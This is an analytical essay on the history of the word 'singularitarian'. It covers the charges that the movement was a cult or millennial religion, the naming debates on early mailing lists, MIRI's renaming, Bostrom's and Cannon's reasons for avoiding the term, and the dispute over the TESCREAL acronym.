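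These denials are weak evidence, because a leader who wanted obedience might say the same things. Better evidence is whether people disagreed with Yudkowsky and what happened when they did. One of Carrico's regular commenters, who signed himself jimf, wrote that all cults encourage their followers "to relinquish independent thought and judgment". By that standard the singularitarians of the early 2000s do fairly well. In the movement's own FAQ, Worley described the Principles as only Yudkowsky's ideas. A member of the first list asked for a vote on the group's name. On SL4, Goertzel defended Kurzweil against Yudkowsky, and Hibbard told Yudkowsky that the Institute's central theory was flawed. Yudkowsky did reply to Hibbard, though scornfully.

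Yudkowsky nevertheless had great influence. He wrote the definition of a singularitarian, the plan for a seed AI and the theory of Friendly AI, and when he stopped believing in hurrying toward the Singularity, the Institute changed course too. He may simply have persuaded his colleagues. But a singularitarian who thought he was wrong about Friendly AI had few other places to go. Goertzel had his own AI project, and Hibbard could publish his objections, but neither ran an institute devoted to the Singularity.

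## Was it a religion? The charge of millennialism

Critics who called singularitarians a cult were mostly describing how they behaved towards a leader. Others objected to the belief itself, which looked to them like Christian hope in technical language. They called it millennialism, the belief that a coming total transformation will replace the present order with a far better one. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars also apply it to movements without a God. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) gives revolutionary socialism and fascism as examples.

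In that wide sense, most singularitarians of 2000 probably were millennialists, but their critics usually meant something more damaging. The strongest form of the charge is that singularitarians' confidence must have come from a wish to be saved, because the evidence couldn't account for it. They hoped for an end to death and for a mind far wiser than ours that would look after everyone, and they expected both within their lifetimes. Some of them organised their lives around this expectation, though in 2000 there was little evidence that either was close. On this argument, the same wish has been producing dated prophecies for two thousand years, and all of them have failed.

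### The techno-Rapture

In the draft he posted to the Extropians' list in January 2002, Hughes called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture" for "secular, alienated, relatively powerless, techno-enthusiasts". In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals imagine it, Jesus takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind to suffer. Hughes traced the Singularity's roots to a millenarian impulse found in many cultures, citing an essay by John Bozeman on technological millenarianism. Yudkowsky looked up the essay and replied that Bozeman mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence of any link.

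In the March version, Hughes kept both the phrase and the citation, but he now conceded that the belief had rational grounds, which he thought no other millenarian movement had. Hughes, who was on the left himself, also compared the Singularity to Marx's revolution. Both were supposed to be sudden, worldwide breaks caused by technology, after which nobody could predict the shape of society. He offered no interviews or surveys to show that singularitarians felt alienated or powerless.

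The science journalist John Horgan was harsher. In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), he admitted that at 54 he would love to believe in the Singularity, but he attacked the familiar estimates of when computers will match the signals passing between brain cells. He objected that neuroscientists had no idea how those signals become perceptions and memories.

Horgan developed the point in *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, an updated version published in Scientific American. The timing of neural signals, as well as their number, may carry information, and a single neuron may do far more computing than a simple switch. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told him that even a complete recording of a brain watching a red bus would not reveal what its owner felt. To interpret Rose's own brain, someone would need his whole life history, including the time he was nearly run over by a bus as a child.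 Horgan concluded that the Singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for it, "the rapture for nerds", and told engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead.

Horgan's evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. If he was right about the brain, nobody will copy a mind into a computer soon, which is a serious problem for Kurzweil's hopes. But the singularitarians of 2000 wanted to create greater-than-human intelligence, and an AI need not imitate a brain. Yudkowsky later told Horgan that he didn't expect the first strong AIs to come from neuroscience, any more than he would have expected the first aeroplanes to look like birds.

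*Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue that carried Horgan's article, made a better point about wishful thinking, which was that believers predicted fabulous advances soon enough to offer themselves everlasting life. Someone afraid of dying has little use for a conscious computer 400 years from now and wants it within 25. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, though a stronger test would be to check whether older forecasters put the Singularity earlier than younger ones do, as they would if each were fitting it into his own lifetime.

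### Waiting for the kingdom or building it

On 7 January 2002 Hughes answered Yudkowsky's complaints. He said he felt millennial longings himself, saw no shame in them, and meant the term as "a sociological observation not an epithet". He then divided millennialists into two kinds, using terms from Christian theology. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years of peace, and postmillennialists expect him afterwards.

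Hughes was interested in what each view requires of people. In his account, premillennialists believe that most of humanity is damned and will perish in a time of tribulation, while an elect few are taken up. Postmillennialists believe that the better world will come only if people work hard to make this one into the Kingdom. He gave a Buddhist example, in which the world grows rich and peaceful under a just government that gives up its authority when the next Buddha arrives. He placed Yudkowsky among the postmillennialists because Yudkowsky was working for the Singularity and wanted everyone to benefit.

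Yudkowsky objected to this. He said that if Hughes meant only the universal hope for a better world, he should find another name for it, since "millennial apocalyptism" suggested a particular tradition, with "a God that thinks in base-ten round numbers". He also pointed out that Hughes's draft had used millennialism to explain why people held beliefs that Hughes considered false and harmful. That is a fair reading of the draft. A writer who attributes an opponent's belief to an ancient impulse before examining the reasons for it is criticizing the belief as well as describing it.

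Hughes's classification was right about effort and about who would benefit, but it fits the expected course of events less well. Postmillennialists have usually expected the world to improve gradually, whereas Yudkowsky expected a sudden break and feared that a nanotechnological war would come first if AI was late. His picture of events was closer to the premillennial one, except that it had no elect.

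Ten years later, Hughes was less generous. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, he described singularitarians as a "millennialist spinoff sect" of transhumanism. In his account, the World Transhumanist Association had given up the apocalyptic message to look respectable, and the singularitarians took it over. He wrote that most of them had a "Left Behind" expectation, in which they and other well-connected technologists would merge with superintelligence. His main evidence was Moravec's books, so he was repeating his earlier claim about elites and said little about the people who had joined Yudkowsky.

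Hughes now called the Singularity Institute's version "messianic", because a small group of programmers hoped to decide between catastrophe and paradise by writing the right code. He considered this semi-monastic project a form of magical thinking. His description of the group's ambition is accurate, but "magical" is the wrong word for an attempt to design software, however overconfident. Yudkowsky's definition of a singularitarian had required technological means and excluded rituals. This counts against the charge of magic but not the charge of millennialism, because Hughes was writing about people who expected technology to do what earlier believers had expected of God.

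### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, made the most detailed comparison with religious texts. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the pattern he found in both ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and popular books on robotics. Believers divide the world in two, feel alienated in the half they live in, and expect to enter a glorious new world in purified bodies. In the robotics books, the division is between mind and body, and people enter the new world by uploading themselves.

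In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) names Moravec's and Kurzweil's books as the principal texts. For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life, among others. The pattern he describes therefore fits singularitarians in Kurzweil's sense better than it fits the activists.

| Feature | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky around 2000 |
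|---|---|---|
| The mind is precious and the body holds it back | Yes | Partly. He thought brains poor hardware, but a singularitarian need not want to leave his body. |
| Distress at the world as it is | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die. | About 150,000 people die every day. |
| A glorious new world | It is coming inevitably. | It may come if people build it, but superintelligence might kill everyone. |
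| New bodies | People will upload their minds. | Optional |

The most important difference is whether the outcome is inevitable. In the ancient texts, God has already decided how history will end. Moravec and Kurzweil thought evolution made the outcome inevitable, while Yudkowsky thought it depended on what programmers did.

In 2010 Geraci left open whether the predictions were plausible, but he thought they were important either way because they influenced how the public and governments saw robotics. He went further in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), writing that the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", since no apocalyptic vision had yet come true.

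### Three claims that need different evidence

Geraci later used a belief's origin to judge whether it was true, and Hughes and Horgan sometimes did the same. A person could accept any one of the three claims below and reject the other two.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The belief has religious origins. | Proof that its authors drew on religious sources, or a comparison of cultures with different religions | A list of similarities |
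| It works like a religion for the people who hold it. | Interviews, surveys and observation of what believers do | The origin of the idea |
| It is false. | Technical reasons why superhuman AI is impossible, distant or less important than believers think | The origin of the idea, or its emotional appeal |

Geraci has the best evidence on origins because he also looked at Japan. Japanese writers on robots drew on Shinto and Buddhism, in which objects can be sacred and a robot can share in the Buddha-nature. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals to welcome the first industrial robots into factories. Popular Japanese writing on robots did not centre on escaping the body. This suggests that Christianity and Judaism shaped the Western version, although Japan and America differ in many other ways.

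The activists' idea also has nonreligious sources. Neither Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor Vinge's appeal to hardware trends requires a religious premise. Religion may still have affected how people imagined the result. Yudkowsky, an atheist, called the best outcome he imagined Apotheosis, which means becoming a god.

Hughes said in 2002 that the Singularity could be real and people could still be inspired by millennial traditions when they heard about it. Yudkowsky answered that because the Singularity was real, there was no need to appeal to those traditions. But the traditions can still influence people who accept an argument that doesn't depend on them. Yudkowsky himself mentioned that people on SL4 occasionally made such appeals, and that he rejected them as harmful.

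The claim about function is harder to judge because few people studied the early community firsthand. In a later LessWrong discussion, *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, a religious participant listed ten parallels between the site's transhumanists and an Abrahamic faith. He compared Friendly AI to God, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to resurrection, and Yudkowsky's collected essays to scripture. Much of his list concerns transhumanism in general, and the essays did not exist in 2002.

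Another participant observed that religion consists of beliefs and of practices such as worship, prayer, the study of received texts, devotion to charismatic leaders, rites of passage and financial support for institutions. The singularitarians of the early 2000s had texts that everyone was supposed to read, an admired founder and an institute that took donations, but a political party or a school of psychoanalysis may have all of these too. Singularitarian manifestos and FAQs prescribed no worship, prayer, or ceremonies for births and deaths.

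Religious movements often survive a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it, as the Seventh-day Adventists did after Christ failed to return in 1844. Yudkowsky instead abandoned his central plan around 2002, years before its target date, because he decided that his own design would have killed everyone. He still believed that superintelligence mattered more than anything else, so a critic could still say that his faith survived the change in doctrine. But he gave up the comforting part of that faith, which is hard to explain if he was looking for comfort.

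Critics adapted the religious comparison to cover both hope and despair about the singularity. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* presents Kurzweil as a prophet of immortality and Yudkowsky as someone who feared "the day of judgment". Beth Singler, who contributed to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, argues that anxiety lies behind both. She may be right about many people. But if the comparison fits a man equally well when he promises paradise and when he predicts extinction, it does little to explain why he believes either.

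Some sympathisers don't mind the label. Replying to a later version of the charge, a writer in Asterisk said that if working together for a better world makes a community a religion, they are "all for religion". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who uses the word only as an insult, but not to a critic who, like Hughes in his 2008 essay, thinks the hope distorts people's judgement. Hughes argued that millennialists tend to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about them, and that knowing about these biases helps separate sound assessments from cultural baggage. Used this way, the comparison shows singularitarians where to check their reasoning without implying that they are wrong.

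### Can psychology show that the belief is false?

Yudkowsky's main reply in 2002 was that singularitarians gave technical arguments, and that critics had to show what was wrong with those arguments before attributing the belief to religious fervour. He pointed out that people had always wanted to fly and had invented winged angels, yet the Wright brothers still built a working aeroplane. The example shows that an ancient wish can come true, but not that this one will, since alchemists also wanted to live forever and their elixirs didn't work.

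He went too far in adding that the desire for a massive change for the better was evidence of millennialism only if critics could prove the change technically impossible. A person can pursue a feasible goal in a millennial spirit. Employers could grant the eight-hour day, for example, but some early socialists expected it to redeem mankind.

Horgan put the question to him directly in 2016, asking why he was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. He asked what would happen once an AI could do the work of improving itself. Suppose that an improvement of size d lets it find further improvements of size kd, which lead to others of size k²d, and so on. If k stays below 1, the total is

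d + kd + k²d + … = d/(1 − k).

With k at 0.5, the later improvements together only double the first gain, and the process dies out. With k at 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is about 117 times as large as the first, and the process continues until k falls. The value of k depends on facts about algorithms, and asking whether believers fear death cannot reveal it. Yudkowsky added that some people would be escapists whichever way those facts turned out, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence against the belief.

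This is right about the facts, but a forecaster's psychology can still affect how much to trust him. A reader who can't assess the technical case may accept Kurzweil's date of 2045 because he is a distinguished inventor. When she learns how badly he wants to live that long, she should give his date less weight. His wish isn't evidence that the date is wrong, though, so she should end up roughly as unsure as she was before she heard of him.

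Geraci's argument from past failures has a similar limit. Failed apocalyptic prophecies are a good reason to be sceptical of anyone who announces a date for the end of the world. They are a weaker guide to machines, because earlier prophets had no working device that was improving from year to year. Geraci conceded that technical trends were "more promising" evidence than a vision in the night. His better objections were technical. He argued that exponential growth can't continue forever and that email software is a long way from a godlike machine.

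Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, based the charge on evidence rather than psychology. A fideist believes on faith, without support from reason or experience. They found neither kind of support for the Singularity and concluded that believers were fideists, a position that even religious philosophers such as Descartes and Leibniz considered little more than wishful thinking. But Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all argued from premises that others could dispute. If their arguments fail, the people who relied on them were mistaken, not believing on faith. The term does fit someone who was certain of the Singularity without ever having looked at the arguments.

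### What AI's progress changes

In 2008 Horgan wrote that computers could not tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. His later version omits the sentence. Computers now learn the distinction from examples, and AI systems also write software, prove theorems and contribute to AI research. Superhuman AI is much more plausible in 2026 than it was when Hughes and Horgan wrote. Geraci remarked in 2018 that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, but that is now out of date about intelligent machines. Uploading has made no comparable progress. The success of AI also does not show that a superintelligence would be kind or would end death.

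Later progress doesn't change why people were singularitarians in 2000, since a prediction made for bad reasons can still come true. Whether they were reasonable depends on the arguments and evidence they had then, and the boldest of them were wrong about the dates. Progress does make it harder to establish that the belief serves a religious need for people who hold it today, because there is now so much ordinary evidence for it that a critic can no longer treat the belief itself as a sign of that need.

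Researchers would have to measure how the belief affects people. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a psychological study of this kind, which found that people's ideas about how the world will end predict whether they want to prevent threats such as climate change and AI or ignore them. No one ran such a study on the members of SL4.

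## Why some sympathisers refused the name

Sympathisers as well as critics worried that singularitarians had a creed and a leader. In September 2000, people on the Extropians' list who took the Singularity seriously questioned whether its supporters needed a special name. Some later sympathisers also gave up the word "Singularity", though most kept many of their earlier beliefs.

### The argument of September 2000

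The discussion began with a proposal to shorten "singularitarian". Yudkowsky replied that the singularitarians had already raised the matter on their own list, where John Smart had recently asked for a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians". Smart was a teacher in Los Angeles who ran the website Singularity Watch. It is unclear which name he preferred or whether the vote took place.

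John Grigg, another subscriber, suggested "Eliezerarians", with a winking face. "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg!" Yudkowsky answered. "This is not a cult." He added that it wasn't even a hunter-gatherer tribe, and that other people cared what he thought only because they were "walking in the same direction". He told Grigg to read the Singularitarian Principles, especially the one on Independence, under which each singularitarian would carry on even if all the others died. That principle does reject leaders, but Yudkowsky had written the principles himself, so sending a doubter to them was a poor way to show that the movement did not revolve around him.

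The writer Damien Broderick proposed "Vernans", since Vernor Vinge had the better claim to priority. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. "We don't care about the Singularity meme; we care about the Singularity itself," he wrote. He said that, in theory at least, his own opinions and Vinge's mattered only if they were true, and if his turned out to be wrong, "out I go with last week's dishwater". Vinge would also have been an odd namesake, because he had told Broderick that his concept of the singularity was "really quite limited", and Broderick acknowledged that enthusiasts, himself included, took the idea much further than Vinge did.

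Naming opinions after people was a running joke on the list. The following February, a subscriber, Spike Jones, defined "Yudkowskism" as the belief that strong AI would come before nanotechnology, and "Drexlerism", after the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, as the belief that nanotechnology would come first. Anders Sandberg added "Sandbergism", the belief that the singularity would be a "swell" involving a large part of society and not a "spike" involving one or a few agents. In these jokes, Yudkowsky was one regular among several with a pet theory. Grigg's joke was more pointed because it named the whole group after Yudkowsky.

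Somebody had also asked whether mathematicians called themselves "logarithmarians". Yudkowsky replied that people do take their names from their work, as mathematicians, geologists, mechanics, librarians and carpenters do. J. R. Molloy, another regular, countered that Einstein worked with mathematics but called himself a theoretical physicist, and that Karl Marx worked in a library but didn't call himself a librarian ("he started a cult"). Molloy had also mentioned the Wright brothers as men who worked with machines, but Daniel Ust objected that they worked on bicycles. Molloy eventually proposed "Singulariters".

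Broderick made a better objection by accepting Yudkowsky's rule. He wrote that people who build superintelligent machines already have names taken from their work. They are AI theorists, engineers or cognitive scientists, whether or not they think a singularity may result from it. People working towards nanotechnology are materials scientists or computational chemists. If Yudkowsky wanted a name for the subject as a whole, Broderick suggested "Singularity Studies", on the model of Cultural Studies and Elvis Studies.

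Broderick was right that the rule didn't produce the word "singularitarian", but the name of a trade couldn't have replaced it. Few AI researchers in 2000 were trying to create greater-than-human intelligence, and Brian Atkins, who helped fund the Singularity Institute, didn't need to be an engineer to support that goal. "Singularitarian", like "abolitionist", described a purpose that people in different trades could share. Yudkowsky would have had a stronger case if he had compared himself to an abolitionist instead of a carpenter.

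### "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence"

The transhumanist artist Natasha Vita-More raised the most serious doubt. She did not much mind what the list's members called themselves, though she would have been content to name the list "Singularity" and let its members be individuals, whether Extropians or some other kind of transhumanist. She was more concerned about the Institute. She asked whether it was trying to research the coming Singularity and find ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". People who studied superintelligence came from many technological, mathematical and design fields, and she thought a belief system might narrow what could become an enormous field of study.

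"Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said people should debate to decide what to do, not to show off "how uncertain you're pretending to be". He added that he and his colleagues had refined their analysis until they knew that one course was significantly more promising than any other available, and that time was valuable. Atkins, by then a director of the Institute, was more conciliatory. He pointed out that Smart was working on the "other stuff", such as spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences.

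Any organisation has to choose a project, and the Institute's choice didn't stop anyone else from studying the subject. But Yudkowsky's reply would hardly have reassured anyone who feared that a belief system was closing off questions, because he claimed to know which course was best when he could have called it his best guess. About two years later he concluded that his own design would have wiped out humanity. Vita-More had not predicted that mistake, but a wider field of study would have had a better chance of finding it.

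### Four objections and what people kept

Over the following years, people had four main objections to the name:

- It sounds like a creed. This was close to Vita-More's worry, and the "logarithmarians" made fun of the same thing.
- It suggests a leader, as Grigg's joke implied.
- It implies that the Singularity is good, or bound to happen.
- After 2005, it suggested agreement with Ray Kurzweil.

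Only the objection about goodness and inevitability concerns the future. Someone who disliked the name for any other reason could hold every singularitarian belief and still want a better word.

Smart's own substitute was "Singularity Watcher". During the argument Molloy posted the text of Smart's website, which describes such a person as "not necessarily convinced (or happy!)" that the Singularity will happen, but unwilling to let it catch them off guard. This is even less demanding than Mark Plus's original definition, since a watcher need not believe anything in particular.

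Smart thought the growth of information processing "must always continue to accelerate", and he described the Singularity as apparently inevitable, a view closer to Kurzweil's than to Yudkowsky's. Forecasters' estimates of when it would begin ranged from 10 to 140 years away. Smart had been researching the subject full time for about a year and planned to continue for the rest of his life. He told visitors to buy Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* immediately, and argued that understanding the Singularity would help people invest. His teaching was a kind of activism, meant to help people manage the change ethically, but it was not an attempt to create a superintelligence.

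Broderick disliked the name partly as a matter of taste. In December 1996, halfway through writing a popular book on the Singularity, he told the list that his own term, "the Spike", was shorter than Vinge's "Singularity" and easier for people who weren't physicists or mathematicians, and that he hoped it would catch on. Since he had already tried to replace "Singularity" with a one-syllable word, he was unlikely to welcome "singularitarian". He still expected superhuman intelligence, and did as much as almost anyone to publicise the idea.

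### The Institute changes its name

By 2013 the Singularity Institute no longer wanted "Singularity" in its name. The first reason it gave in its January announcement was contractual (MIRI, 2013). It had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had acquired the Singularity Summit the previous December.

The Institute had separate reasons for choosing such a bland new name. It had discussed the name at length and done market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be general. The announcement gives the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples. Some supporters would complain that "MIRI" didn't express what the Institute did, but according to the market research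 this was "a feature, not a bug". The name was also easy to spell and pronounce.

The Institute had also passed its training in rational thinking to the Center for Applied Rationality and planned to concentrate on technical research. When its new website opened in February, MIRI described this as a shift away from "movement-building". "Singularitarian" had been the name of a movement, so the Institute now had less use for it.

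The announcement doesn't mention religion, cults or Kurzweil, though the researchers' dislike of a partisan name resembles Vita-More's worry about a belief system, and Kurzweil had co-founded the university that people were confusing with the Institute. But the Institute did not say it was renouncing singularitarianism, and it stressed that its mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". People who longed for superintelligence could support that mission, as could people who expected it but dreaded it.

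Supporters disagreed about the change. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader disliked it, perhaps out of nostalgia, but trusted the staff to have their reasons. Another suggested testing for nostalgia by asking how you would feel if the Institute had always been MIRI and was now adopting the old name. A third thought "machine intelligence" sounded less worn than "artificial intelligence". Someone else asked what snappy term was left for the idea that exponential improvement in many technologies would bring very big changes.

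Yudkowsky wrote on his personal website, in a text from 2013 or later, that "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. He continued, "So forget the word; here's the issue." Horgan, for one, had taken him for a follower of Kurzweil.

Yudkowsky oversimplified the word's history when he said that it had a much narrower meaning at the Institute's founding in 2000. He was already complaining about looser uses in his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that March, so Kurzweil's book did not start the confusion, though it made it worse.

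Yudkowsky dropped the word but kept almost all the ideas. He still expected technology to produce minds smarter than any human, and he still thought an intelligence explosion possible. He also argued that a mind able to rewrite itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. The goals of the first such mind might therefore settle the future of all intelligence that began on Earth, which is a reason to work on its design beforehand, as singularitarians did. By then, though, Yudkowsky considered everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

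### Why Bostrom wrote about "superintelligence"

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience, but avoided the word "singularity". Bostrom explained in the opening chapter that people had used the word in "many disparate senses" and that it had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these had nothing to do with his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

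Hostile critics had been complaining about millenarianism for years, but Bostrom made the same complaint as a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. He objected that the word brought in ideas he didn't need, but he did not say that people who used it were wrong about the future.

One of these arguments was that economic history suggests a leap is coming. Bostrom described it using the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy takes to double in size.

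| Kind of society | Doubling time | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industrial | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another change of the same size followed, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days, which Bostrom rounded to about two weeks. It is hard to imagine how that could happen without minds much faster than ours. But two past accelerations are a small sample for predicting a third, and Bostrom put little weight on the pattern. He thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously, which did not depend on extrapolating from past growth.

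Bostrom was less certain of the event than most singularitarians had been. Surveys of experts gave a median estimate of a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, but he thought the experts underestimated the chance of later dates. He believed the subject would deserve serious attention even if an intelligence explosion were fairly unlikely. Yet he thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI sooner than the experts expected, and he considered both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely than they did.

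He also no longer thought that people should hurry. According to Goertzel (2015), Bostrom argued in the book for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even restricting it to a small group of government-approved researchers. Yudkowsky's Principles of 2000 had opposed that kind of suppression.

Others still linked Bostrom to his past after he changed his vocabulary. The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, traced the book to ideas he had met two decades earlier as a transhumanist, in a movement whose members thought accelerating technology might culminate in the Singularity. Among people who work on AI safety, however, his preference prevailed. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity* reports that people used "singularity" inconsistently and that the alignment community no longer uses it much. David Wood, who still calls himself a singularitarian,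 has to begin by separating the word's meanings, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* discusses four definitions.

### Cannon's four reasons

Unlike the others, Lincoln Cannon objected to more than the word. He called himself a transhumanist, and in 2016 he gave four reasons for not also calling himself a singularitarian.

Cannon's first reason was that people associate singularitarianism with unqualified enthusiasm for the Singularity. He defined the Singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people with our present intelligence to predict or control it, and he considered it neither good nor evil in itself. He suggested that experiencing one might be a sign of failure, because it would mean people had not managed to stay "in the driver's seat".

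He also rejected the idea that the Singularity is inevitable. He said it might be, but that nobody could know for certain. Because beliefs affect behaviour, he argued, it might be "practically essential to believe we can make a positive difference". This is a sensible wager. If our choices matter, people who think so will make better use of them, and if they don't matter, little is lost by trying. But the argument doesn't show that trying will work.

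His third reason was that some people associated the name with indifference to what happens to humanity, which he considered immoral. He wanted people to develop artificial intelligence, but not at the expense of human intelligence. Finally, he found the word "singularitarian" cumbersome, though he said this alone would not have stopped him from using it.

Cannon's objection to inevitability applies to Kurzweil and Smart but not to Yudkowsky, whose activism depended on the belief that the Singularity was not inevitable. The objection to indifference does apply to Yudkowsky's definition, which included people who expected humanity to die and still wanted superintelligence built. The objection to enthusiasm applies only in part, because under Yudkowsky's definition singularitarians could want one kind of Singularity without wanting others.

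Cannon also said he advocated "human transformation into superintelligence, radically compassionate and creative". Yudkowsky's short definition of a singularitarian covers him, because he wanted people to bring about greater-than-human intelligence and the definition does not require that intelligence to be artificial. Cannon's own definition nearly covers him too. He defined a singularitarian as someone who advocates "the idea" of the Singularity, and then wrote that he thought the concept was important and deserved attention. But he refused to advocate the event, as he defined it. He thus conflated the two things that Yudkowsky had separated in 2000.

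### Can a label fit people who disown it?

Some labels, such as "Methodist" or "member of a political party", apply only to people who agree to them. Others depend only on what a person believes or does, so a man who believes in no god is an atheist even if he hates the word. Plus's believer sense of "singularitarian" works like "atheist". Yudkowsky's activist sense is mixed, since he described being a singularitarian as a personal decision but also set tests of will and action that anybody could apply to somebody else.

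| Person | Believer sense | Activist sense |
|---|---|---|
| Smart, 2000 | Yes | Arguable. He worked on preparing people for the Singularity. |
| Broderick, 2000 | Yes | Doubtful. He popularised the idea. |
| Vita-More, 2000 | Probably. She wrote of the "oncoming Singularity". | Nothing she wrote in the argument suggests it. |
| Yudkowsky, after 2013 | Yes, under another name | Yes, until he began campaigning for a ban |
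| Bostrom, 2014 | Doubtful. He called it a serious possibility. | Doubtful. He worked on surviving it. |
| Cannon, 2016 | No. He left open whether it would happen. | Arguable. He wanted superintelligent human beings. |

Most of the people who avoided the name therefore fit at least one sense of it, so their refusal does not settle whether it applied to them. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who often argued with Carrico, instead accepted the name without believing in the singularity. Singularity Weblog's *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church*, which introduces an interview with him, describes him as a singularitarian who doesn't believe in the singularity. That is possible only if the name also refers to an attitude or a group of friends.

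### Gebru and Torres's acronym

The question became a public dispute when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres included singularitarianism in the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a movement for expansion into space, closely related to Extropianism. The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

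Like Cannon, Gebru and Torres found the word "singularitarianism" cumbersome. They wanted to explain why companies were spending so much to build AI with general, human-like abilities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their 2024 paper, whose subtitle links this goal to eugenics. By Torres's account, early drafts were nearly unreadable because they kept repeating such long words, and the acronym TESCREAL made them shorter.

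They included singularitarianism mainly for historical reasons, and much of that history is accurate. An Extropian coined the word, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in Extropian circles, and Yudkowsky's institute ran the Summits with Kurzweil. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's "boosters" and "doomers" can be understood only through these common origins.

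Torres also applies the label to people who reject it. Torres accepts that they may reasonably dislike the acronym, since it was meant for people its inventors consider dangerous, but argues that it can still be accurate. Torres says people in Silicon Valley seldom call themselves transhumanists for the same reason that nobody bothers to announce that the Earth is round. One reader objected that anyone could defend a slur that way.

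Torres is right that a description can be true of someone who resents it, but whoever applies it has to show that the person meets a fixed test. The comparison with the round Earth makes this too easy, because it treats silence as agreement. Torres's own test is that a "TESCREAList" must think people ought to create posthuman beings, whether transformed humans or machines that replace us.

This test does not match any of the older meanings of "singularitarian". Someone who expects a singularity and dreads it is a singularitarian in Plus's sense but fails Torres's test. Someone who works to build a superintelligence that would look after human beings exactly as they are fits Yudkowsky's definition but probably fails the test too. Cannon passes, although he refused the name, and as a declared transhumanist he might not object to that part of the description. The "S" in the acronym indicates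 where some of the ideas came from but doesn't identify who holds them now.

### Brennan's objection

Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, granted that the acronym may help outsiders notice assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are causing deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

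Brennan complained that Torres seldom distinguishes the assumptions behind a conversation from the beliefs of the people taking part in it. Brennan wrote that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them, whereas an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements.

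The 2024 paper seems to have been more careful than this. Globaia's guide to it notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build general AI. Torres likewise denies saying the groups are identical, and compares them to places on a large wall map, which look separate up close but merge from across the room. Torres thinks even Yudkowsky differs from the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, in only one important way: he wants a superintelligence to share human values.

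How broadly to group these thinkers depends on what one wants to know. Yudkowsky and Andreessen may be close together, and far from Torres, on whether human beings should eventually give way to something greater. But Yudkowsky would vote for a government ban on superintelligence and Andreessen would vote against it. Torres, who according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research, would vote with Yudkowsky.
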